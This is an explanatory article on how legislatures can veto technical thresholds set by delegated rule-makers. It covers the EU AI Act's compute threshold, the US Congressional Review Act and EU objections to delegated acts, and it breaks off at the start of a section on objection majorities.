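# Legislative vetoes over technical thresholds set by delegated rule-makers

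## Why technical thresholds are delegated and how legislatures can check them

Legislatures often pass laws that depend on a threshold they have not set. A statute may require permits from large polluters, or safety work from the developers of the most powerful AI models, and let an agency, a minister or the European Commission decide what counts as large or most powerful. Legislatures commonly keep some power to reject that decision. In the United States, Congress has this power under the Congressional Review Act. In the European Union, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can object to measures the Commission adopts. In the United Kingdom, many ministerial rules go through either a "negative" or an "affirmative" procedure in Parliament. All of these procedures predate AI regulation, and the EU's now applies to a threshold for AI models.

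### An emission limit and a compute limit

A threshold is a simple decision rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group advising the state, describes it as comparing a measured quantity with a set value and giving more regulatory scrutiny to whoever is above that value. A delegated threshold is a number or technical criterion that decides whom a law covers, set by a rule-maker. The rule-maker is a body the legislature has empowered, whether an agency, a minister or the Commission.

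One program under the US Clean Air Act requires a permit for any facility that can emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant if it belongs to a listed category, such as chemical plants, or 250 tons if it does not. Congress wrote both figures into the Act, so they are not delegated. If Congress had instead required permits from "major" emitters and told the Environmental Protection Agency to choose the tonnage, a 100-ton limit would be a delegated threshold, and a chemical plant emitting 90 tons would be exempt because of the agency's decision. The Act does delegate the national air quality standards, which the agency sets under an instruction to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety.

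In the AI example, training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a huge body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures a machine's speed in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also distinguishes the two terms. A cluster of chips that sustained 10¹⁸ operations per second would take 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, to perform 10²⁵ operations.

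Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and extra duties follow. The legislature chose this first number, but under the same article the Commission is to amend it by delegated act, a Commission measure that supplements or amends non-essential parts of an EU law. Any later number will therefore be a delegated threshold.

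Raising a compute threshold means that fewer models are covered, although a higher number sounds stricter. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Of the 25 for which it gave numerical estimates, only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10²⁶. GPT-4, at roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵, is above the lower threshold and well below the higher one. These estimates are rough. Where Epoch had to infer compute from a model's test scores, its method was off by a factor of about 2.2 on average. Even so, a rule-maker that moves the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ relaxes the law, and a chamber that blocks the change keeps more models covered.

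Counting training operations is useful because developers can estimate the total before training starts, and capabilities tend to rise with it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and deciding on safeguards only after that. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing compute regime counts training, and none attaches duties to inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it.

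### Why legislatures give the choice away

The usual explanation for delegating technical thresholds is expertise. People want clean drinking water and safe medicines, but nobody expects legislators to master water chemistry and pharmacology before they vote, to use the examples in *Delegation to Nonexperts*. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, add that a chamber may lack the time to settle the details or may be too divided to agree on them. If a chamber delegates because it is divided, the agency inherits the political dispute, and legislators may well resume it when the agency's threshold comes back to them for review.

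The need for frequent updates is probably the strongest reason to delegate AI thresholds. The compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to figures in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, enough to go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, if trends continued. If nobody revises a threshold, it will cover more and more models, many of them no longer remarkable.

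A stale threshold can also miss models it should catch, because better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the California draft, that such a threshold may err in both directions at once.

US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and *Legal Considerations* judges that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. This is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a way to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. Legislatures sometimes delegate less. SB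 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold, but only a new statute could have changed the accompanying $100 million training-cost threshold.

Delegation is faster than legislation but can still be slow. A US agency normally has to publish its proposal, take public comments, respond to them, and wait at least 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. The frontier would advance sixteenfold in two years at the growth rate above.

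Legislators may also delegate to avoid blame. Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, reviews the abdication hypothesis, which holds that members of Congress care more about re-election than about controlling policy, so they take credit for a popular goal and let an unelected body answer for the burdens of meeting it. Postell thinks this explains only part of their behavior, because members keep trying to influence agencies after delegating to them, and agencies often respond.

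*Delegating for Trust* suggests that legislators also delegate to gain the credibility that comes from an agency's open, reasoned procedure. The need for expertise doesn't fully explain delegation, since Congress could hire more experts of its own. If that is right, a veto without reasons puts some of that credibility at risk.

A rule-maker may want something the legislature does not, a problem political scientists call bureaucratic drift. An agency that wants a wider remit might set a compute threshold low, while one close to the industry might set it high. Arnold and Bernardo say legislators typically fear overreach, in which a law about extreme risks ends up governing mundane chatbots, or the number of regulated models grows by several orders of magnitude.

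Congress used the phrase "small electric motor" in legislation without settling whether it covered motors above 1 horsepower. In 2010 the US Department of Energy defined it as a motor of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small and that the department had exceeded its powers. The department won in 2011, under a doctrine of judicial deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

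Legislators have other ways to hold a rule-maker to their purpose. They can summon officials to hearings or cut budgets, but Postell notes that these controls take effect only after the decision, use up members' time, and pit them against people who know more than they do. Legislators can also act beforehand by writing into the law whom the agency must consult or how far its updates may reach. A veto falls between these two kinds of control, giving the legislature a dedicated procedure for stopping or cancelling a decision the rule-maker has already made.

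### Who advises, who adopts, who may reject

The EU AI Act separates the experts who advise on a delegated act from the Commission, which decides on it, although public argument tends to blur the two roles. Under *Chapter XI*, the Commission must consult experts designated by each member state before it adopts a delegated act. It then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council at the same time. Their only power over the act is to refuse it, and either of them may do so by objecting.

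The distinction matters when a legislature votes against a threshold, because someone will say that politicians have overruled the experts. They may have, but the experts may also have offered a range from which the rule-maker picked one end, or the rule-maker may have departed from their advice altogether.

Technical advice never fully determines a threshold. Arnold and Bernardo compare thresholds with speed limits: choosing 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but governments have to choose. Experts can estimate how many models lie above each possible threshold and how well compute predicts a dangerous ability. But the choice also depends on how bad it would be to burden a harmless model compared with missing a harmful one, and an elected chamber has some claim to a view on that.

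### The working parts of a veto

Any veto over delegated rules has five working parts, and most of the differences between countries come down to how they fill them in.

1. What the rule-maker must submit. Ministers in the UK "lay" an instrument before Parliament, which starts the process. Whatever falls outside the duty to submit also escapes the veto. Commission guidelines, for example, use 10²³ FLOP to help identify general-purpose AI models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Those guidelines are guidance, a published statement of how a body will read or apply the law, so the procedure for objecting to delegated acts does not reach them.
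2. How long the review period lasts. This is the time in which the legislature may reject the rule under special procedures. It is 40 days for a UK instrument under the negative procedure, and three months for a delegated act under the AI Act, with a possible extension of three more.
3. The default, meaning what happens if the legislature does nothing. Under the UK's negative procedure the rule stands, so opponents have to find the time and the votes. Under the affirmative procedure it falls, and that work passes to the government.
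4. How many votes a rejection needs, and whose. In the EU, either an absolute majority of the Parliament or a qualified majority of the Council is enough. In the US, both houses must pass a joint resolution of disapproval, and the President must then sign it or Congress must override the President's refusal.
5. What follows a rejection. UK ministers may come back with a revised text. US law is harsher and bars a new rule that is substantially the same, unless Congress later authorizes it. If the rejected rule would have changed an existing threshold, the old number normally remains in force, so a vote against a new number is in practice a vote for the old one.

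In most systems the chamber can only accept or reject the whole text. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, records several arguments against letting Parliament amend it. Ministers make rules so that Parliament can spend its time on larger matters, and line-by-line amendment would use up that time. It would also encourage members to repeat debates they had lost on the original Act, and would blur the line between passing a law and filling in its details. With a technical threshold, a chamber that could change 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ would also be setting the number itself, without the expertise it had delegated the job to obtain.

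The drawback of a veto is that members can only accept or reject the whole instrument. A member who wants a smaller change to the threshold has to choose between the proposed number and the existing one. Rejecting the number also means losing the other provisions in the instrument, even if everyone supports them. Lord Hope of Craighead, a former judge, told the committee that without a power to amend, many of the debates were "really just empty shadowboxing". The committee did not propose such a power. It asked ministers to withdraw defective instruments and bring back better ones, which works only if ministers are willing.

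### Democratic authority or party politics

These checks may give thresholds set by experts a democratic authority they would otherwise lack, or they may replace technical judgment with party politics. Knowing how the procedures work is not enough to tell which.

Critics of agency rulemaking have complained both that it is the work of unaccountable bureaucrats and that it is a presidential power grab. *The Misleading Argument Against Delegation* (2016), a post on the US environmental law blog Legal Planet, calls this combination incoherent because the same process cannot be both. That conclusion may be hasty, since an agency could ignore voters on one rule and serve a party on the next.

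One argument for a legislative check is that an agency's rule has less democratic legitimacy than a statute, which gains legitimacy from the effort of passing it through elected chambers. Giving legislators a chance to reject the rule might supply some of the missing legitimacy. But Bruff and Gellhorn (1977), in *Congressional Control of Administrative Regulation*, studied five US programs with an older form of veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983, and judged that extending it to all agency rules might interfere with reasoned decisions.

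Chambers seldom use these powers, so open votes provide only part of the evidence. Kaeding and Stack expect the main effect to come earlier, in private bargaining, when a rule-maker adjusts its proposal to avoid a fight. They leave open whether such bargaining makes the rule-maker more accountable or gives interest groups another way to win concessions. A threshold could change to the same number because legislators thought it covered the wrong companies or because a lobbyist reached the right committee member.

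## The US Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule by a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress used to have an easier legislative veto, which a single house could often exercise alone, until the Supreme Court struck it down in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

### Chadha and the end of the one-house veto

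Jagdish Chadha came to the United States on a student visa and stayed after it expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, using a power Congress had delegated to the Attorney General. The same statute allowed either house of Congress to cancel a suspension, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled six, including Chadha's. The Senate did not vote on the cancellations, and the President had no part in them.

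The Court ruled against the House's veto by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the veto was a legislative act because it altered the legal rights of people outside Congress, and that the Constitution requires both houses to pass such a measure and present it to the President. Justice Byron White noted in dissent that nearly 200 statutory provisions contained such vetoes. He thought Congress would now have to either write hopelessly detailed laws or give agencies power without keeping a check on it.

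Chadha's case concerned deportation, but two weeks later the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to agency rules. Since then, Congress has been able to overturn a rule only by passing a law, which requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The Congressional Review Act could not change that requirement, but it made passing such a law faster, mostly by removing obstacles in the Senate.

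### Which decisions Congress can review

The Act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) calls this the broadest definition of a rule in that statute. It covers any agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy.

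The Act excludes rules of particular applicability (those for specific parties), rules about an agency's management or personnel, and rules of internal procedure that don't substantially affect outsiders' rights. It also doesn't cover agency orders, which decide individual cases, or presidential actions. But it can cover guidance, even if the agency never asked for public comments.

Whether Congress can use the Act against a delegated threshold depends on the threshold's form. A number that applies to every polluter or every AI developer would normally be a rule, and probably still would be if an agency published it as guidance. A decision that one company's factory or model is above the number would probably be an order, and Congress could not use the Act against it.

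One of the rules Congress has overturned did little more than set a threshold. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued it in late 2024 to define the "larger participants" in the market for digital payment apps. The rule would have brought companies outside the banking system under the bureau's supervision if they handled at least 50 million consumer transactions a year. The bureau had raised the threshold from the five million it first proposed, which exempted many companies before Congress voted. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists the rule among those overturned in May 2025.

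### Submission, and what GAO does

Before a rule can take effect, the agency must submit it to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The submission includes the rule's text, a short statement about the rule and its proposed effective date. GAO also receives the agency's full cost-benefit analysis.

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs classifies a rule as "major" if it finds an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, a major increase in prices, or significant harm to competition or innovation. For each major rule, GAO has 15 calendar days to report to Congress on whether the agency followed the required steps. GAO does not comment on the rule's substance or quality, so members can learn from its report that an agency has analysed the cost of an emission limit, but not whether the limit is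 sensible.

Agencies sometimes don't submit an action to Congress because they don't think it is a rule. Taken literally, the Act would then prevent Congress from disapproving the action, since members may introduce a resolution only after Congress receives the rule. To get around this, a member asks GAO for a formal opinion on whether the action is a rule. If GAO decides that it is, the Senate treats the opinion's publication in the *Congressional Record* as the start of the review period.

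Failing to submit a document to Congress can expose it to review long after its publication. In March 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a bulletin on discrimination in car loans arranged through dealers, but did not submit it. GAO concluded in December 2017 that the bulletin was a rule, and Congress cancelled it in May 2018. An agency that puts a threshold into guidance may avoid congressional review for a while, but a later Congress could still cancel the threshold.

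### How a resolution reaches a vote

Once Congress has received a rule and the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, has published it, several clocks start. They count days differently.

| Step | Time | Which days count |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing a resolution | Within 60 days of continuous session | Every calendar day, except when either chamber is away for more than three days under an adjournment resolution |
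| Forcing it out of a Senate committee | After 20 days | Calendar days |
| Passing it in the Senate under special procedures | Within 60 days of Senate session | Only days when the Senate is in session |

The third period can last many months, because the Senate does not meet every day.

The Act sets the wording of a one-sentence resolution, which names the agency and the rule and declares that the rule "shall have no force or effect". The Senate committee that receives the resolution may send it to the floor but may not amend it. If the committee does nothing, 30 senators can sign a petition to remove the resolution from the committee. Any senator can then move to take it up, and the Senate votes on that motion without debate.

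Senate debate on the resolution lasts at most ten hours, nobody can offer amendments, and a simple majority decides. Most other bills need 60 votes in practice, because a minority of senators can otherwise filibuster, keeping debate open indefinitely. Since 30 senators' signatures are enough to get a resolution out of committee, a minority party can force a public vote on a rule it has little hope of defeating.

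The House has no such shortcut. A resolution that its majority leaders don't want to schedule will very likely not advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021). Supporters can try to gather signatures from a majority of the House, but that works only on a resolution introduced there, so they often introduce matching resolutions in both chambers.

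Each resolution can cover only one rule and must cover all of it. The House has passed bills that would let Congress bundle rules from the last year of an outgoing administration into one resolution, but the Senate never adopted them. Under another provision, a major rule might take effect early if either chamber votes to reject a disapproval resolution, though the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how that would work.

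Congress gets a second period to review rules that arrive late in its annual session. If the session ends within 60 Senate session days or 60 House legislative days of Congress receiving a rule, the periods for introducing and acting on a resolution restart in the next session, on the fifteenth day that each chamber meets. This was meant to give Congress its full time whenever a rule came in. In practice, it also lets a newly elected Congress review rules from the last months of the previous administration. Excluding land-use decisions and California emission waivers, the oldest rule that Congress cancelled in 2025 dated from September 3, 2024.

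### What happens to the rule, and to the next one

A disapproved rule loses its force at once and is treated in law as though it had never taken effect. Congress can also use disapproval to reverse deregulation. In September 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed methane limits for new oil and gas facilities. Congress disapproved that rule in June 2021, which restored the earlier limits.

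The Act bars a new rule that is "substantially the same" as a disapproved one unless a later law authorizes it, but it does not define "substantially the same". Its sponsors suggested that the record of debate on a resolution could show the agency what Congress objected to. That seems optimistic, because the resolution includes no reasons and members who vote the same way may dislike different parts of the rule.

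The first rule that Congress cancelled under the Act, and the only one until 2017, was a Labor Department rule on ergonomics, the design of work to prevent strain injuries. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had worked on the rule for about ten years and published it a week after the presidential election of November 2000. The rule relied heavily on thresholds. When a worker reported a strain injury, the employer had to check the job against a screening list, which included more than four hours a day of steady keyboard or mouse use and lifting more than 75 pounds at once. If the job exceeded one of these levels, the employer could have further duties. The Senate voted to disapprove the rule by 56 to 44 and the House by 223 to 206, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution on March 20, 2001.

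OSHA has not issued another general ergonomics standard. It turned instead to voluntary guidelines and to enforcing employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious hazards. The legal bar only partly explains this. The Bush administration did not want a new standard, and any replacement would have faced the same business opposition. The Obama administration did not issue one in eight years either, and the bar gave it an extra reason for caution. If OSHA had raised the keyboard threshold from four hours to six, for example, it would have been unclear whether the new rule was lawful.

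Any numerical threshold could run into this problem. Suppose Congress rejected a rule covering AI models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the agency then proposed a threshold of 10²⁷. It would be unclear whether this was the same rule, because it would cover far fewer models but could keep the same metric, duties and purpose. The agency might have to spend years on the new rule without knowing whether it was allowed to issue it.

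Replacing a cancelled rule is harder when a statute requires the agency to have one. Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they pay to governments. In February 2017, Congress cancelled the commission's rule but left the requirement in place. The commission issued a new version in December 2020, which let companies report payments in larger groups instead of contract by contract. The Labor Department also issued a new version of a cancelled rule on drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits.

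By 2021 these were the only two final rules that agencies had reissued after a disapproval, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies reissued both under President Trump, who had signed the disapprovals, and both had changed in the direction that critics of the originals wanted. They therefore provide little evidence of how far a hostile administration could go in restoring what Congress had rejected. The few agencies that have reissued allegedly similar rules have each argued that the new rule was meaningfully different.

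Courts may not be able to settle the matter, because the Act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Most courts that have considered this provision, including several appeals courts, read it as covering every statutory question that arises under the Act. A few trial courts think it protects only Congress's actions and leaves those of agencies open to challenge. It is especially uncertain whether a company could ask a court to decide that a new rule was substantially the same as a disapproved one.

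### Why success follows a change of president

Congress had used the Act to cancel 43 rules by October 1, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service: one in 2001, 16 in 2017–2018, three in 2021–2022, and 23 in 2025–2026. Members introduced more than 461 resolutions between 1996 and 2024, of which 20 became law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congressional Review Act*. More than 70 of the resolutions targeted the EPA.

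Each of those four Congresses began as a new president replaced one from the other party, and the new president's party controlled both houses. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own administration's rules, so disapproving a current rule usually requires a two-thirds majority in each house to override the veto, which the Congressional Research Service calls a de facto supermajority requirement. A new president has no such reason to protect the predecessor's rules, and the second review period gives the incoming majority a chance to disapprove the latest of them.

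Disapproval is possible when a new president's party controls Congress, but it is not guaranteed. Barack Obama's party controlled Congress when he took office in 2009, but Congress cancelled no rules.

A president may also sign a resolution disapproving a rule from an independent agency, over which the White House has less control. In July 2017, six months into President Trump's first term, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, led by an Obama appointee, issued a rule restricting arbitration clauses in financial contracts. Vice President Mike Pence broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate to pass the disapproval resolution, and Trump signed it.

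In 2025 and 2026, Congress also overturned some much older decisions. GAO lists an April 2022 decision on Alaskan oil land, overturned in December 2025, and a January 2023 decision on federal land in Minnesota, overturned in April 2026. Congress could still overturn them because publication alone does not use up the review period. The new majority could therefore overturn decisions made well before the last months of the Biden administration, which makes the Act more powerful than its 60-day periods suggest.

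### Three votes on December 3, 2026

On December 3, 2026, in the last weeks of the Republican majority, the Senate voted on two resolutions against California emission standards and on whether to take up a third, about endangered species. California had written the standards, but they required federal approval, so the first two resolutions were against the EPA's decisions to approve them.

The first concerned ships in port. California requires certain ships to turn off their diesel engines while docked and plug into electric power, or to capture their exhaust. The standard has applied to container, passenger and refrigerated-cargo ships since 2014, and the state's air regulator credits it with cutting their smog-forming emissions by 80 percent. California tightened the standard and extended it to more types of vessel from 2023.

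Stone (2026), in *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships*, reported that Republicans argued the rule raised costs for consumers and the capture technology was not ready. Supporters of the rule disagreed, including Senator Alex Padilla of California, who said the state had spent hundreds of millions of dollars modernizing its ports. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach have together invested more than $400 million in shore power, which is available at every container and cruise berth at the Port of Los Angeles. But most ships at Long Beach have complied by using barges that capture the pollution, so the state of that technology matters. A senator who thought it worked for container ships but not for oil tankers could not vote to revoke the rule for tankers alone.

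The Senate voted 51 to 48 on December 2 to take up its own version of the resolution, as Incumbent's *Motion to Proceed to S.J. Res. 209* (2026) records. The next day it passed the House's version, H.J.Res. 210, by 51 to 46. The House had approved that text in September by 216 to 211, so it could go straight to the President. Republican senators voted 51 to 2 in favor, and all 42 Democrats and both independents who voted were against, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026), a page on a vote-tracking site. A technical assessment would be unlikely to divide senators so neatly by party, though they may sincerely disagree about the cost of shore power.

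The second resolution, on cleaner engines for tugboats, ferries and other harbor craft, passed 50 to 39. Both went to President Trump for his signature, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules for Ships* (2026). If he signs them, they will add two to the October total of 43.

The third resolution was against a Trump administration rule titled "Rescinding the Definition of 'Harm' Under the Endangered Species Act" (Newsroom America, *Senate Floor Today*, 2026). The Act forbids harming a protected animal, and for decades the regulatory definition of harm had included significant damage to habitat that kills or injures wildlife. That definition helped decide whether the law applied to a landowner who cleared a forest, so it was a delegated threshold without a number. The Senate voted 51 to 36 against taking up the resolution (U.S. Senate, *Votes*,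 2026). An attempt in June to save limits on mercury pollution had also failed (Davidson, *Senate upholds Trump's mercury rule repeal*, 2026).

### Whether California's waivers are rules

The votes on ships and harbor craft depend on a disputed reading of the Congressional Review Act. The Clean Air Act generally prevents states from setting their own emission standards for vehicles and engines, but California can ask the EPA for a waiver, and other states can then copy its standards. For decades the EPA said its waivers for California were not rules. They look more like orders, which decide a particular applicant's request and fall outside the Congressional Review Act.

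In early 2025 the Trump administration's EPA sent Congress three waivers and described them as rules. GAO advised that they were orders, and so did the Senate parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who advises on procedure. The Republican majority still passed resolutions disapproving the waivers, and Trump signed all three on June 12, 2025. One ended California's authority to phase out sales of new gasoline-powered cars by 2035. California sued, and the case was still pending in November 2026.

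In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, which it had granted between 2009 and 2024 for cars, trucks, and lawn and garden equipment. *Senate Republicans join attack on California pollution rule waivers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that by August, Republican senators had introduced disapproval resolutions, including one on a waiver from the Obama years. California sued again. The EPA replied that the Act allowed Congress to review the waivers and barred courts from intervening, according to Law360's *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*.

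Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington seemed torn at a hearing in August. She worried that agencies "could willy-nilly decide" what was a rule and what was an order, but she also questioned whether she could hear the case (Guillén, 2026, *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump's air waiver rollback*). On September 2 she issued a preliminary injunction against the EPA, finding that California was likely to win.

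Howell called the EPA's earlier position "irreconcilable" with its new one. She saw two possible explanations, according to Mindock (2026), *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*. Either the EPA had changed the waivers' legal status, which would be a separate agency action that a court could review, or it had changed nothing and its head, Lee Zeldin, had mislabeled the waivers in his reports to Congress. Howell ordered the EPA to do everything in its power to restore the position before June (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

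The EPA's argument has some basis. A waiver answers one state's application, but it can change the market for cars across much of the country, since 17 states have adopted California's standards. It also has future effect, as a rule does. A court that considered only practical effect might well treat a waiver as general policy. But the argument is hard for the EPA to make because it relied on the opposite view for decades, as did everyone who obtained a waiver or invested under one.

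Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republicans asked an appeals court on November 4 to overturn Howell's ruling. They argued that she had usurped Congress's authority over its internal rules, despite the Act's express limit on judicial review. By then the Senate had "effectively run out of time" to vote on the four waivers under the special procedures (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). Even if the Republicans win the appeal, this Senate may no longer be able to cancel those waivers by simple majority.

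Shepardson describes the injunction as covering those four waivers, so it apparently did not stop the December votes on ships and harbor craft. But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, says in Newsroom America's *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules* (2026) that the court found the administration had acted unlawfully in submitting the ship and harbor-craft approvals too. Stone expects the state to sue if Trump signs the resolutions.

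If the EPA wins, an administration could search its predecessors' decisions for ones that nobody had thought were rules and send them to a friendly Congress, which could cancel them by simple majority. The bar on similar rules would then limit later administrations. An agency would be choosing what Congress reviewed under an Act that Congress designed to control agencies. If California wins on Howell's reasoning, agencies would have less freedom to relabel old decisions, but courts would gain a role that most judges have thought the Act denies them.

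### A Democratic Congress from January 2027

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the Act "may take on a different role", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026). They will be able to introduce resolutions against new Trump administration rules and will have a second period to review rules that reached Congress late in 2026, probably from the summer onward. House leaders can schedule votes, and in the Senate a simple majority will be enough to send a disapproval to the President.

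Trump can then veto it. If every member votes, an override needs 67 senators and 290 representatives. The closest precedent comes from his first term, when Democrats held the House. In March 2020 ten Republican senators joined Democrats to disapprove an Education Department rule that made it harder for students to have their loans cancelled if their colleges had defrauded them. Trump vetoed the resolution in May. The House vote to override him was 238 to 173, well short of two-thirds, so the rule remained in place.

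Democrats cannot cancel a threshold by themselves, but they may still find such votes useful. Vetoing a disapproval resolution makes the President publicly responsible for an unpopular rule, and the threat of a vote may persuade an agency to compromise, particularly if some Republicans are uneasy. Democrats can also ask GAO whether guidance that the administration never submitted counts as a rule. A finding that it does might open a new review period.

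Rules from independent agencies may not be a much better target. Presidents are more willing to give those up, but in February 2025 Trump ordered these agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review, so he is more likely to regard the rules as his own. Democrats' best opportunity will probably come in early 2029, if they hold both houses and win the presidency. They could then use the second review period against rules from the last months of Trump's term.

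## How the European Parliament and Council object to delegated acts

In the EU, either the European Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act without the other's agreement. This is close to the one-house veto that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*, but the EU's treaty allows it. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in force since December 2009, a law may empower the Commission to adopt delegated acts that supplement or amend the law's non-essential elements. Amending a law means changing its text, for example by replacing a 100-ton limit with an 80-ton limit. Supplementing it means adding something the law left open, such as how to measure the tonnage.

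The parent law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. It may also provide that the Commission's act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within a set period, and that either institution may revoke the power.

### Essential elements

The Commission cannot use a delegated act to settle the essential elements of a law, even if the Parliament and the Council would allow it. The leading case on what counts as essential is *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. It arose under an older procedure, which had the same limit.

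The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on crossing its external borders, described border surveillance in general terms and allowed "additional measures" to govern it. In 2010 the Council used that power to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules let border guards stop, board, search and seize ships, and take the people on board to another country. They also covered rescues and where to land the people rescued.

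The Parliament could have vetoed these rules but sued instead. The Council argued that the Parliament had missed its chance to challenge them. The Court disagreed, because parliamentary review cannot replace judicial review. The Parliament can therefore challenge a delegated threshold in court even if it chose not to veto it.

The Parliament also won on the substance. The Court held that a legislature cannot delegate provisions that require political choices within its own responsibilities. Rules on what border guards may do to a ship required such choices because they involved weighing conflicting interests, and the guards' powers could vary widely depending on the result. The rules could also interfere so seriously with people's fundamental rights that the legislature had to be involved. The Court rejected the Council and Commission's view that the legislature could decide for itself what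 was essential. That decision must rest on "objective factors amenable to judicial review", which depend partly on the field, so a legislature cannot make a provision non-essential just by calling it that in the law.

A definition on which a whole prohibition depends could well fail this test. If a law banned "hazardous" toys and left the Commission to define hazardous, the ban might cover almost every toy or almost none, and the Commission would be making most of the political choice. The delegation would be more likely to pass if the law described the harm to prevent, chose the metric and set an initial number, leaving the Commission only to keep the number up to date.

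In the sea patrols case, the Parliament argued that definitions setting the scope of a law are essential. The Court did not adopt so broad a rule, so a delegated threshold isn't automatically unlawful. But the Court's test is hard to apply to thresholds, since almost any cut-off involves weighing interests to some degree. A court would have to judge how much of the choice legislators had already made in the law.

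The same dispute came up in 2020 over the Commission's proposal to set the EU's post-2030 path to climate neutrality by delegated act. The Parliament's legal service concluded that this was incompatible with Article 290, according to Agence Europe's *Legal opinion from European Parliament revokes use of delegated acts*. The law the Parliament and Council adopted the following year did not give the Commission that power.

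### From draft to vote

EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2015)216* (2016) reproduces the procedure that the Commission agreed with the Parliament and the Council in 2016 for consulting national experts on a draft. Commission officials send the experts the draft before the meeting, and afterwards they must state their conclusions and how they will proceed. If they later change the substance of the draft, the experts get another chance to react. The Parliament and the Council receive every document at the same time as the national experts and can send their own experts to the meetings, but no expert can block the draft.

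The same agreement (Council of the European Union, 2015) also requires the Commission to assess the likely impact of a delegated act if it expects the act to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. Members who want to contest a threshold may therefore have an official estimate of its effects.

The review period starts once the Parliament and the Council both have the adopted act in all the official languages. It normally lasts two months, and either can extend it by two more. A law can set a different length, as the AI Act does. The Commission normally sends no acts from July 15 to August 20 or from December 22 to January 6, so that review periods don't start while members are away.

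In the Parliament, the committee responsible for the parent law examines the act and can vote to propose an objection. The Parliament did not want only committees to have this power, so when it designed the procedure, it also let a political group or at least 40 members put forward a motion, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's legislative work.

The full Parliament then votes, and it sometimes overrules its committees. The two committees responsible backed an objection to a delegated act that labeled some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable, but the Parliament rejected the objection in July 2022. Repasi argued in *The 'Taxonomy Delegated Act'* that the act went beyond what delegated legislation may do by dealing with essential elements. The Parliament could consider this argument alongside any other reason for objecting.

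If either chamber objects, the act fails, but nothing in the standard clauses prevents the Commission from adopting a revised version with a different threshold. The EU has no equivalent of the American bar on a new rule that is "substantially the same" as one Congress has disapproved.

### The majority an objection needs

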